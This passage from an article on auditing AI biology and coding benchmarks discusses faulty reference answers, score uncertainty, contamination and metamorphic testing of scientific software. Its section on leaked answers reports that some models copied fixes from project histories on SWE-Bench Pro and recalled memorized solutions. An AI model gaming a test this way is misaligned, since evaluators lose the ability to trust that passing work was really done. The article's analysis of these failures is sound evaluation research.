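| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% | 2.7–7.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 8.2–16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0% | 11.0–21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | 22.5–35.1% |
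| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 31.5% | 24.3–38.9% |

The difference between Sol and its Pro mode could easily be due to chance. More reasoning clearly helped, though, since Sol passed only 3.7% of the time with its reasoning turned off.

A model that usually makes good decisions can still have a low pass rate. If a problem has six decision points and an agent independently gets each right 81% of the time, it will pass about 28% of the time. But Sol's failures were concentrated on particular problems. It failed all ten attempts on 45.7% of the problems and solved 30.2% at least half the time. If it had a 28.7% chance of solving every problem, it would fail all ten attempts on only about 3% of them. Some problems must contain something that Sol consistently gets wrong, or be faulty themselves.

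OpenAI has published newer scores on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, which lists that model at 37.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3%. Sol's score is 3.6 points higher than in the paper, so the problems or the settings have probably changed. The 4.8-point gap between the two models on the launch page is therefore a fairer measure of progress. The page leaves out the Claude Fable models because they refuse most of the questions. OpenAI said in June that agents might saturate the benchmark by the end of 2026, which would require much faster progress than these scores show.

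Comparisons also have to use the same problems. OpenAI gave 50 of the harder problems to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, and Sol's pass rate on those is only 16.3%.

Li and Ho think the main weakness is a gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. In one example, the agent must estimate how a genetic variant affects the amount of a protein. The instrument measures six fragments of the protein, but the variant distorts the measurement of two of them. GPT-5.5 removed four bad calibration runs and corrected for differences between plates, then averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol made similar corrections but also estimated the variant's effect on each fragment separately, and left out the two that disagreed with the others.

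The difference can be large. If four fragments showed an effect of 0.5 and the two distorted ones showed −0.4, averaging all six would give 0.2 instead of 0.5. GPT-5.5 had treated the visible defects as a data-cleaning problem, without checking what else they implied about the measurements.

This explanation is plausible, but Li and Ho base it on examples they selected and on the models' own summaries of their reasoning, and they don't count how often it applies. OpenAI quotes a somewhat different impression from Lex Flagel, one of the outside reviewers. Flagel thought most of the agents failed on discrepancies in the data, such as swapped ancestry labels, because they weren't cautious enough, which sounds more like a failure to notice the discrepancies.

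Reviewers surveyed by OpenAI estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours, while an agent's attempt costs several dollars. But Li and Ho report no human pass rate, and experts who couldn't ask the data's producers questions might fail many of the problems too.

### What simulations leave out

A simulated dataset contains only the problems its builder thought of. Real data also have problems nobody expected, which scientists often discover by asking a colleague or finding a note in a laboratory record. Anthropic similarly considers it unclear how closely performance on real data matches performance on SciGym, a benchmark in which a model runs experiments in a simulated laboratory.

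Li and Ho reply that they start from analyses that scientists do, and that outside experts checked the problems for realism. One reviewer, the geneticist Alexander Strudwick Young, thought that a graduate student would have struggled with them without repeated feedback from an experienced supervisor. But Li and Ho concede that they didn't try to reproduce the missing documentation, scale or peculiarities of real studies. The numbers can also be odd. For example, 28% of the DRX1 partners are carriers, which is high for a serious inherited disease. The carrier rate for cystic fibrosis is about 4% in people of northern European descent.

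A benchmark may also reward agents for assuming that the data is flawed. Every GeneBench-Pro problem has at least three points where the obvious choice may be wrong, so that assumption will usually be right. With real data, it could lead an agent to throw out good measurements because they disagree with the rest. Builders could test for this by including some datasets with no hidden flaw.

The objection gives more reason to doubt a high score than a low one. An agent that overlooks a batch effect in a tidy simulation will probably overlook one in real data, where other irregularities make it harder to see. But even an agent that finds every simulated flaw may miss a kind that no builder has simulated, so a builder who relies on simulation should also include some tasks with real data.

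### Hidden facts about real samples

The 99 questions in BioMysteryBench use real data, and their answers don't depend on an analysis. Anthropic had bioinformatics experts write the questions. Each expert found a dataset and asked about something that the experimenters had controlled or that a separate test had confirmed.

For example, one question is which virus has infected a patient, given the RNA from a sample. The answer is known without analyzing the RNA data because it comes from a PCR test, which detects a virus by copying its genetic material. Other questions are which gene the experimenters had disabled, which organ some cells came from, and which two samples belong to a third person's parents.

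The agent works in a container with standard tools. It can install more and download reference genomes from public databases. Grading only the final answer avoids the main difficulty with published studies, but the score doesn't measure whether the reasoning was sound.

Anthropic gave each question to up to five experts. It labeled 76 questions human-solvable because at least one expert solved them, and the other 23 human-difficult because none did. Unlike a benchmark based on expert conclusions, this one could keep the questions that experts got wrong, because their answers didn't come from an expert's analysis.

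#### Results

Claude Opus 4.6 answered 77.4% of the human-solvable questions correctly and 23.5% of the human-difficult ones, averaged over five attempts. Many of its successes on the difficult set came from questions it solved in only one or two of the five attempts. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 30% on the difficult set.

Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*, a blog post by a company that sells data-labeling software, reports higher scores for later models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 40.0% on the difficult questions, while Claude Fable 5 scored 46.1% on the difficult questions and 83.9% on the solvable ones. However, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that passes most biology requests to Opus 4.8. If the safeguard was on, Fable 5's score partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers. Either way, the 6.1-point gap between the two models amounts to fewer than two of the 23 questions.

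Anthropic concludes that its latest models are ahead of human experts on some tasks. The models did solve questions that the panel missed, but splitting the questions into two sets exaggerates their lead. The panel scored zero on the human-difficult questions by definition, so any success on them counts as beating it. Some of these questions may also be easier than they look. If 30% of experts could solve a question, a panel of five would miss it 17% of the time.

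Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had two common strategies for solving the difficult questions. Sometimes the model recognized a pattern from its knowledge of the literature, where a person would have had to combine several databases. When it was unsure, it often tried several methods and chose the answer they agreed on. On one of the solvable questions, though, the model's prior knowledge misled it.

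#### Can the data reveal the answer?

A recorded fact about an experiment can be true but impossible to detect in the data. For example, an experimenter might disable a gene by deleting a few of its DNA letters. The cell can no longer make a working protein, but it may still copy the gene into RNA at almost the normal rate. Someone with only a table of RNA counts might then be unable to tell which gene was disabled.

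Anthropic therefore required every author to submit a validation notebook, a document whose code shows that the signal is in the data. It reasoned that checking an answer is much easier than finding it, so an author can prove that a question is fair without being able to solve it from scratch.

The notebook rules out questions with no signal, but it doesn't prove that the answer is unique. Suppose the notebook confirms that the disabled gene's activity fell by 60%. If the activity of 200 other genes fell by as much, an agent with the same data would have little reason to pick the right one. A better notebook would rank all the genes by a rule that doesn't use the answer, and show that the disabled gene ranks at or near the top. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can be sure whether the questions that neither people nor models have solved are impossible or just very hard.

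The record can also be wrong. Toker, Feng and Pavlidis (2016), in *Whose sample is it anyway?*, compared the recorded sex of people in published gene-activity studies with the sex indicated by genes whose activity differs between men and women. They found apparent mix-ups in 46% of the datasets, though usually in only a few samples. A benchmark builder who asks about a recorded fact should look for independent confirmation, such as the PCR test in the virus question.

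### CompBioBench: facts that the builders create

Builders can also take a real dataset and change something in it themselves, instead of relying on old records. Researchers at Genentech and its parent company, Roche, did this for CompBioBench, which Nair and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology*. Its 100 tasks cover fields such as genomics, single-cell analysis and human genetics. According to Genentech's *CompBioBench v1 Leaderboard*, the builders gave each question a single correct answer by creating artificial data, adding artificial signals to real data, or scrambling or removing the labels of real datasets.

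For example, a builder could take RNA data from 20 men and 20 women, swap the labels of one man and one woman, and ask which two samples are mislabeled. The noise in the data is real, but the builder knows the answer because they made the swap. To confirm that the question is solvable, the builder can check that genes on the Y chromosome are active in the sample now labeled female.

This works only if the original labels were right. If the laboratory had already mixed up another pair, a careful agent would correctly report four samples and lose marks. Builders should therefore check the original labels the same way before they change anything.

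Claude Opus 4.6 solved 81% of the tasks, and 69% of the hardest ones, according to Anthropic. It scored similarly, 77.4%, on the human-solvable questions in BioMysteryBench. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, scored only 16.0% on GeneBench-Pro. All three benchmarks have answers that don't depend on a published analysis, so this alone doesn't determine how hard a task is. The scores probably differ because many questions in the first two ask for one identifiable fact, such as a virus or an organ, while GeneBench-Pro requires precise numbers at the end of a long chain of decisions. A crude analysis is often enough to recognize the right virus, but not to calculate a risk of 0.00277.

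### Truth sets and Genome in a Bottle

For some measurements, scientists have spent years building truth sets, which are real data from particular samples with trusted answers established by independent measurements. One example is the checked list of tumor mutations that Alioto and colleagues compiled.

The best-known truth sets come from Genome in a Bottle, a consortium led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It provides DNA from seven people, including two families, each with two parents and a son, together with a list of each person's variants. Anyone can sequence the DNA, run a program that looks for variants, and compare its output with the list.

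The consortium can't look up the true genome, so it relies on different technologies making different mistakes. For the first version, *Integrating human sequence data sets provides a resource of benchmark SNP and indel genotype calls* (Zook, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) combined 14 datasets from five sequencing technologies, using seven programs to align the reads and three to find variants.

Where the datasets agreed, they accepted the result. Where the datasets disagreed, they looked for signs of a known kind of error in one of them, such as reads that fit several places in the genome, and gave that dataset less weight. If this didn't resolve the disagreement, they left the position out. The families provide another check. Almost every variant in a child is also present in a parent, so a variant that appears only in the child is usually an error.

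A truth set consists of two files, a list of variants and a list of the regions where the consortium trusts that list. Inside these regions, any position that isn't on the variant list should match the reference genome, so false positives can be counted as well as missed variants. A program's output outside these regions isn't scored.

#### The regions that are missing

The excluded regions are mostly the difficult ones, such as long repeats, stretches of DNA that occur in several nearly identical copies, and places where the number of copies varies between people. Short reads from these regions match more than one place in the genome, so the technologies may all give the same wrong answer.

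Longer reads have reduced the problem. Wagner, Olson and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads*, extended the trusted regions for one of the genomes from 85% to 92% of the reference sequence, excluding the sex chromosomes. They tested the same set of variants, which a program had identified from short reads, against the old and new truth sets. They found eight times as many missed variants with the new one, because the old one left out most of the places where the program failed.

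The remaining 8% can still matter. Suppose it contains a tenth of all variants, and a program finds 99.5% of the variants inside the trusted regions but only 70% of those outside. The benchmark would measure a miss rate of 0.5%, but the program would miss about 3.5% of all variants.

Some of the difficult regions contain genes that doctors test. A companion study, *Curated variation benchmarks for challenging medically relevant autosomal genes* (2022), started from 395 such genes that the standard truth set covered poorly, and built a separate truth set for 273 of them. It also found that the reference genome contained false extra copies of a few genes. Reads from the real gene could match the false copy instead, so programs missed the variants. Hiding the false copies raised the share of variants found in the affected genes from as little as 8% to 100%.

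The truth sets have other limits as a source of tasks for agents. They are public, so an agent with internet access could download the answers, and developers have tuned many variant-finding programs on these genomes. They also cover only a few people. They list variants without identifying which ones cause disease, so a perfect score doesn't show that an agent can tell whether a variant causes disease.

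#### Known mixtures

Gene activity has no fixed true value, since it changes with the cells and their conditions. But scientists can create relationships that must hold by adding synthetic RNA molecules in known amounts or mixing two samples in a known ratio. If a pipeline measures a gene's activity as 100 in one sample and 20 in another, it should report about 80 for a mixture of three parts of the first and one part of the second, provided both samples contain similar amounts of messenger RNA. A result of 50 would indicate an error, even if nobody knows the gene's true activity. A pipeline could still pass this test if all its measurements were wrong by the same factor, because its result for the mixture would be wrong by that factor too. The synthetic molecules can reveal such an error because their amounts are known.

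## Finding faults in a benchmark and reading its scores

Reference answers can be wrong, whether they come from old code, published studies, simulations or laboratory records, so a benchmark needs an audit before anyone relies on its scores. An auditor should first recompute the answers from the data, then look for tasks that strong systems all fail in the same way, and have experts judge the disputed ones. These checks mostly find unfairly hard tasks. To find tasks that are too easy, the auditor must also submit deliberately wrong programs and search for leaked answers.

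### Working out the answers again

Whoever repeats the analysis should get the question and the data but not the reference answer. Someone who has seen the answer may unintentionally choose a method that reproduces it.

Phylo, a company that makes an agent called Biomni Lab, tested four agents on BixBench for *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026). BixBench's questions require an analysis of real data, and even the best agent got about half of them wrong. Users had found the agents more helpful than that, so Phylo looked at the failures. Some were real mistakes, such as confusing genes whose activity had increased with genes whose activity had decreased, but others were caused by faults in the benchmark.

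Some reference answers were wrong. In some cases, the original analysts had run DESeq2 on already normalized data, although the package needs raw counts, so an agent that used the package properly would have failed. Other reference analyses left out samples for reasons the question didn't mention, or used a different file from the one it named.

Other questions had several reasonable answers. One didn't specify whether "benign" genetic variants included those labeled "likely benign". Another asked which biological pathways had changed, without saying whether to test a short list of significant genes or a ranking of all genes.

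Phylo sampled questions from the full benchmark, dropped some of the faulty ones, and repaired others by rewording them or correcting the answer. Experts in the relevant fields helped review the result, BixBench-Verified-50. Phylo deliberately left some gaps that a competent expert should be able to fill.

| Agent | BixBench | BixBench-Verified-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% |
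| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 39.5% | 65.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (GPT-5.2) | 38.5% | 61.3% |

Phylo concludes that much of the apparent failure on BixBench came from faults in the benchmark. That is probably right, but the table doesn't show how much, because its two columns cover different questions. The 50 questions may have been easier than the rest to begin with. Running the agents on the same 50 with the old wording and answers would separate the effect of the revisions from the effect of question selection.

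Phylo's own agent also gained the most, 36.5 points. It may be the best of the four. But a company that looks for faults by studying failures will probably study its own agent's failures most closely, and so find more of the questions where that agent was right but was marked wrong.

### Questions that strong systems all fail

Repeating every analysis takes a lot of work, so auditors need a quick way to decide where to look first. One way is to start with the questions that almost every good model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in LLMs, used 90 questions from four statistics exams. It reports a manual check of every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. The check found two wrong answers in the key of a 28-question high-school exam, one of which listed the right three sampling methods in the wrong order.

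The other two exams with multiple-choice questions had no such errors. Across all the exams, the remaining questions that nearly every model failed were hard, needed an image, or, in the high-school exam, referred to another question. A shared failure is therefore a reason to check a question, but it doesn't by itself justify changing the answer.

A question is more suspicious when the models all give the same wrong answer than when their wrong answers differ. If eight models guessed at random among a question's three wrong options, they would all pick the same one about once in 2,200 times. The true chance is much higher because real models learn from similar text and share misconceptions, but an auditor should still check such a question early.

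#### How selecting hard questions collects wrong answers

Builders who want a difficult benchmark often discard whatever current models can answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects, includes only questions that leading models had failed.

Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, and 50 have a wrong reference answer. The models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions and never match a wrong reference answer. A filter that removes every question where the models match the reference answer then keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

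The benchmark Humanity's Last Exam probably has many wrong answers in chemistry and biology. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes a 2025 audit by FutureHouse, the research organization that publishes BixBench. FutureHouse used human reviewers and an AI system that checked the literature, and found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had incorrect or misleading answers. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. FutureHouse has since published a vetted set of 149 questions. Phan and colleagues checked the same kinds of question themselves and found an error rate of about 18%, which is still enough to distort scores.

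In BioMysteryBench, Anthropic looked for faults among the 27 questions that no human expert had solved. After consulting both people who had attempted them and additional experts, it removed four (about 15%) as malformed or broken, leaving the 23 human-difficult questions. This check would have missed an error in a question that at least one expert "solved", for example if the expert and the question's author had made the same mistake.

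### Having experts judge the disputed tasks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an unusually thorough expert review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 repair tasks, which were the ones OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers judged each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. Three engineers had already reviewed each of the 500 tasks before the benchmark's release in 2024.

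They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, because they required details that a correct repair doesn't need. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description never mentions. A correct repair that gives the function another name fails.
- 18.8% had tests that were too wide, because they checked for behavior the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.
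- 5.1% had other faults.

That makes 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 have no faults. OpenAI describes these tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, yet by September 2026 the top score was 97%. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the best system failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Systems that passed these tasks are more likely to have seen the solutions than to have guessed the missing requirements.

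#### Repairing the faulty ones

Experts don't always agree on or know whether a benchmark question is sound, so Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sorted the questions in Humanity's Last Exam into three groups. They found 668 sound as written, repaired 1,143, and labeled 689 uncertain, noting for each uncertain question what kind of specialist could settle it.

Outside experts separately judged each question's wording, answer and worked solution, and several models made eight attempts at the question. Two teams of experts then independently proposed repairs, and a third group chose between the repairs or combined them. One faulty chemistry question gave molecular masses that no combination of its proteins and lipids could match.

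There were fewer scoring errors than the 1,143 repairs, since some repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score. Wrong answers were still common, occurring in 38.2% of the biology and medicine questions that hadn't passed as sound.

After the repairs, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on the full exam, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on questions whose wording or answer had changed. Its stated confidence on those questions had been far too high, and became much more accurate once the answers changed. High confidence in an answer the key rejects may therefore be a useful warning that the question or key is faulty, and recording it takes almost no extra work.

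The repair teams could see models' proposed answers, so part of the rise in scores may come from experts leaning toward those answers. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but there's no sign that this helped Qwen. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points on the full exam, less than GPT-5.2 did.

Li and Ho fixed their own mistakes when they turned GeneBench into GeneBench-Pro. They dropped three problems that had fatal faults and redesigned another 54. They did the redesign partly to make the problems harder, so these changes don't show that more than half of GeneBench was broken.

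Many of the faults Li and Ho's outside reviewers found needed only a small correction. One problem was about the activation of a cancer gene, but its private solution counted only activation caused by a rearrangement of the DNA. A solver could reasonably have also counted activation caused by extra copies of the gene. Adding "SV-driven" (driven by a structural variant) to the prompt fixed this. Another problem depended on labels for a person's two copies of a chromosome. The reviewer pointed out that such labels are arbitrary, so Li and Ho had to redesign both the prompt and the data.

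These reviewers could read the intended solution from the start, which makes it easy to find bugs in the reference code but hard to notice that a prompt is unclear. It would be better for one expert to attempt the problem without the solution and another to inspect the code.

### Submitting wrong programs

Studying failures can't reveal a test that accepts wrong answers, because those answers pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found this kind of fault in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

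The two reviews disagreed most about tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), and the agents in about 30 (4.1%). Agents are probably good enough to decide which tasks need an expert's attention, but they may miss half of the weak tests. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of faults may be higher.

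A more direct method is to write programs that should fail and see whether they do. An auditor can submit an empty file, a table in the right format filled with one repeated number, and copies of the reference solution with one planted error each. If the tests catch only 12 of 20 planted errors, a passing score is weak evidence that a program is correct.

Suppose the task is to count the affected genes in the airway-cell data at a false discovery rate of 10%, and the reference answer is 4,897. A builder who allows a margin of 20% will accept anything from 3,918 to 5,876. A program that mistakenly uses a false discovery rate of 5% reports 4,070 genes, which passes with that margin but would fail with a margin of 5%.

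Large tables need an extra check. If the tolerance allows every number to be off by a small fixed amount, a program can replace all the numbers below that amount with zero and pass. Budanaz and colleagues therefore also limit the total error of each output, by requiring

‖x − x_ref‖ ≤ rtol × ‖x_ref‖

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in x. Many small errors can then add up to a failure.

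### Leaked answers

Contamination is a system's exposure to a benchmark's answers, through its training data or during the test. Benchmarks built from published science are especially vulnerable, because the paper, the code and the processed results are often all public. The airway-cell analysis comes from a public tutorial, so a model might reproduce the number 4,897 from its training data without analyzing the dataset.

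OpenAI tested whether models had memorized tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, trying to get them to reveal what they remembered. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or solutions word for word. Gemini recited details of a problem and its fix when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 could see the solutions, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed them.

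This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. One example suggests that having seen a task can help a model solve it. A test required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release history that the developers had added such a parameter at about that time. In all, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

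Answers can also leak during the test. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories instead of writing their own.

#### Defenses and their cost in openness

The simplest defense is to keep tasks secret. OpenAI published ten GeneBench-Pro problems, gave 50 to Artificial Analysis, and kept the other 69 private. Humanity's Last Exam also has a private set, which can show whether a model does suspiciously well on the public questions.

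Faults are much harder to find when a benchmark's questions and answers are secret. FutureHouse, Phylo, and Zhai and colleagues could all correct other people's benchmarks because they could see both. Outsiders can't do this for the hidden GeneBench-Pro problems. The ten public problems aren't a fair sample of the benchmark, because Li and Ho chose them only from problems that outside experts had reviewed and kept all 47 unreviewed problems hidden.

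Altering the data lets more of the benchmark stay public. Budanaz and colleagues keep only their test inputs secret, so anyone can inspect the tasks and nobody can memorize the outputs. In biology, a builder could remove one of the airway-cell samples and run the reference analysis again. An agent that still answered 4,897 would reveal that it hadn't computed its answer from the altered data. This works only if the builder can recompute the reference answer, so it doesn't help when the answer is a recorded fact, such as which virus infected a patient.

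Restricting internet access prevents agents from looking up answers during the test, but they may still recall answers from their training data. GeneBench-Pro gives agents no internet access, which is easy to justify because its data are simulated and the necessary software is preinstalled. Tasks with real data often need reference genomes and biological databases, which may contain the original records of the samples in the question. Blocking all internet access would also make the task less like a scientist's normal work.

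Some benchmark builders only make copying less convenient. For example, people must share their contact details to download *BixBench-Verified-50*. OpenAI recommends protecting benchmarks with passwords and adding canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that let AI developers find a benchmark in their training data and remove it. These measures keep benchmarks almost fully open, but they depend on everyone's cooperation.

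The best compromise is probably to publish a random sample of the tasks, let independent auditors inspect the rest in confidence, and release each task with its answer once a new task replaces it. Builders who want to keep everything secret should at least publish how many tasks outside experts have checked and what those experts found.

### How far to trust a score

Even a few wrong reference answers can make a benchmark's scores misleading. If 5 of the 50 answers in a key are wrong, a solver that gets every question right scores only 90%. The errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent solves 90% of the 45 questions with correct reference answers and another solves 80%, for averages of 40.5 and 36. If the weaker agent makes the same mistakes as the key on the other five questions and the stronger agent makes none of them, the weaker agent scores 82% and the stronger one 81%.

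Chance adds more uncertainty. For a score p on n independent questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 80% on 50 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 5.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 91%. The 50 questions in BixBench-Verified-50 come from only 33 datasets, and an agent that misreads one dataset may fail every question about it. If an agent always got the questions about each dataset either all right or all wrong, the standard error would be about 7 points.

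Companies nevertheless compare scores that differ by much less. K-Dense reports that its own agent answered 45 of the 50 questions correctly, and compares this 90.0% with Biomni Lab's 88.7%, a gap of less than one question. Mirror Physics' *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence* reports 92.0% for that company's agent, Axon, but Axon chose from a list of answers, and the score counts its most common answer from five attempts. Without the voting, Axon scored 89.2%. None of these results shows that one agent is better than another.

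Two systems that answered the same questions should be compared question by question, because questions that both solved or both failed don't help to separate them. Suppose that, out of 50 questions, one agent solves eight that the other fails and fails three that the other solves, which gives it a lead of 10 percentage points. If the agents were equally good, each of those 11 questions would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Budanaz and colleagues use to compare success rates. They also calculate in advance that their benchmark, with 40 kernels and one run of each, can reliably detect only changes in speed of at least 1.3 to 2 times.

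#### One success in five, or five in five

As with pass@k, a score depends on how the builder combines repeated attempts. If an agent has a 0.4 chance of solving a task on each try, it will solve the task at least once in five tries 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), and in all five tries 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Both figures accurately describe the same agent, and a reader who sees only "solved" can't tell which one the builder means.

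In BioMysteryBench, two Claude models were less consistent on the human-difficult questions than on the human-solvable ones. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview analyze the models' five attempts at each question. Of the human-solvable questions that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at all, it solved 86% at least four times out of five and 9% only once or twice. On the human-difficult questions, both figures were 44%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's figures changed even more, from 75% and 9% on the human-solvable questions to 22% and 56% on the human-difficult ones.

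The percentages for the difficult set are consistent with each model having solved only nine questions. If so, Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably, one three times, and four only once or twice. Nine questions are too few to estimate the size of the drop precisely, but the 23.5% average still greatly overstates how often a scientist could depend on the model for such questions.

Claude Mythos Preview's explanation was that the model had found a good line of reasoning by chance and couldn't repeat it. Guessing would produce the same pattern, since an agent that narrowed the possible organs to four and picked one at random would be right about once in five attempts.

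A scientist who doesn't know the answer can run the agent several times and see whether the results agree. Taking the majority answer helps mainly on tasks the agent can already do. If each attempt has an 80% chance of being right, at least three of five independent attempts will be right 94% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, this falls to 32%. If the agent misreads the data in the same way each time, the attempts will agree on a wrong answer.

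### Developers who test their own models

OpenAI wrote GeneBench-Pro and LifeSciBench and published its own models' scores on them, and Anthropic did the same with BioMysteryBench. This can bias the results even if nobody cheats. Staff who try out draft tasks mainly on their own models are more likely to notice and fix the faults that lower those models' scores. The bias can also go the other way, because builders who want a hard benchmark will change the tasks their own models solve easily. Testing by outsiders is the best way to find out whether a benchmark is biased and in which direction.

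Artificial Analysis holds 50 GeneBench-Pro problems and can run any company's models on them, but OpenAI wrote the problems and chose which ones to hand over.

BioMysteryBench has had broader outside testing. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) gives scores for 30 models as of November 5, each averaged over three complete runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest at 81.1%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 79.6%, then GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, all at 79.3%. Anthropic's benchmark evidently doesn't give Anthropic's models a large advantage over OpenAI's.

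The published numbers of failed attempts imply that each run had 90 questions, not Anthropic's 99, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. With 90 questions, the standard error at 80% is about 4.2 points for a single run, and the top five are effectively tied. Vals AI's error bars are smaller because they measure only how much the three runs differ. They leave out the chance variation due to which questions are in the benchmark, which repeating the same questions can't reduce.

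Three academic researchers, Qiu, Lyra and Goecks (2026), tested four models on two of the other benchmarks in *Putting AI agents to the test with Galaxy*, running each model three times on every task. When the agents wrote their own code, they averaged 87.2% on BixBench-Verified-50 and 86.7% on CompBioBench. When they used Galaxy, a platform for analyzing biological data, they averaged 87.7% and 87.0%. The researchers work on Galaxy, so they have an interest in the scores of agents that used it, but not in which company's model wins. Seven months after Phylo published its results, the average of four general-purpose models on BixBench-Verified-50 had almost reached Biomni Lab's 88.7%. The benchmark is therefore too easy, or still contains too many faults, to separate the best agents.

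Outside testers' choices also affect the scores. Vals AI uses an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to judge the answers, and counts a refusal by a model's biology filter as a failure. Li and Ho leave out attempts that end in a technical fault or a badly formatted response, though these were fewer than 1% of the total. Counting refusals as failures is reasonable for a scientist choosing a tool, since a refusal doesn't help with the analysis. A tester measuring what a model can do should report refusals separately from wrong answers.

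## Testing a scientific program when no correct output is known

A scientist with new data has no reference answers, unlike a benchmark auditor, who can recompute them. The scientist can still test the program on inputs where at least part of the answer is certain. It makes sense to start with the easiest tests, because comparing a program with two others is of little use if it can't correctly count five reads.

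### Small inputs worked out by hand

To test the counting step of the RNA pipeline, a scientist can write a file of five reads by hand. Two lie inside gene A, one lies inside gene B, one falls between the genes, and one overlaps gene A by a single base. If a one-base overlap counts, the program should return 3 for gene A and 1 for gene B. The last read is the most useful because it tests how the program handles the edge of a gene, and the scientist has to decide in advance whether that read should count.

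This test checks the actual numbers, so it catches a program that halves every count, which many tests miss despite being more elaborate. But five reads are too few to reveal errors that appear only at large counts. For example, a program that stores each count in 16 bits can't go above 65,535 and may start again from zero after that. A very active gene in a sample with 20 million reads could exceed that limit.

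### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic relations predict how a program's output should change when its input changes, and they work even on large, real files. The idea dates from 1998, and Meta, NASA and Google have used it, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). One relation can check any number of inputs, because a program can generate the inputs and compare the outputs.

Two relations are obvious for a read counter. Changing the order of the reads must leave every count the same, and appending a copy of the file to itself must double every count. The table shows the results of the doubling test for four programs when all 1,000 reads in a file belong to one gene.

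| Program | Count for 1,000 reads | Count for the doubled file | Count that doubling requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | Passes |
| Drops the last read | 999 | 1,999 | 1,998 | Caught |
| Stops after 1,500 reads | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | Caught |
| Halves every count | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Passes |

The scientist can tell that 999 and 1,999 are inconsistent with each other without knowing that the right count is 1,000.

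Reordering can also catch the program that drops the last read, but only if the file contains reads from more than one gene. If the last read belongs to gene A in one order and to gene B in another, the two runs will give different counts for both genes. The total will be 999 each time, so a scientist who compares only totals will miss the bug.

Halving is a realistic mistake. Sequencing machines often read both ends of each fragment, so a program that counts fragments when the user wants reads will return half the expected number. It passes both tests because it treats every input the same way. (If it also rounds down, an odd count can expose it. A gene with 1,001 reads would get 500, and the doubled file would give 1,001 instead of 1,000.)

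The review *Scalability and Validation of Big Data Bioinformatics Software* suggests duplicating the reads of just one gene. That gene's count should double and the others should stay the same. This more specific relation can reveal that a program assigns some of one gene's reads to its neighbor, which doubling the whole file can't.

When a program compares two groups, swapping the labels "treated" and "control" must reverse the sign of every effect and leave the p-values unchanged. This test catches a program that always treats the first four columns as the controls, whatever their labels. It doesn't catch the missing line that sets the baseline in the airway-cell analysis, because that program reports every change backwards both before and after the swap, so the signs still reverse.

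#### GNLab and SeqMap

Chen, Ho and colleagues (2009), in *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing*, tried the method on two existing programs. GNLab simulates how genes switch one another on and off. Its input is a network of genes joined by arrows, each with a weight from −1 for strong repression to 1 for strong activation. Nobody can work out by hand what a network of 1,306 genes should do, but Chen and colleagues could write down ten relations. Three of them were:

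- Adding a gene with no arrows must leave all the other genes' activity unchanged.
- Simulating two copies of a network side by side must give the original result twice.
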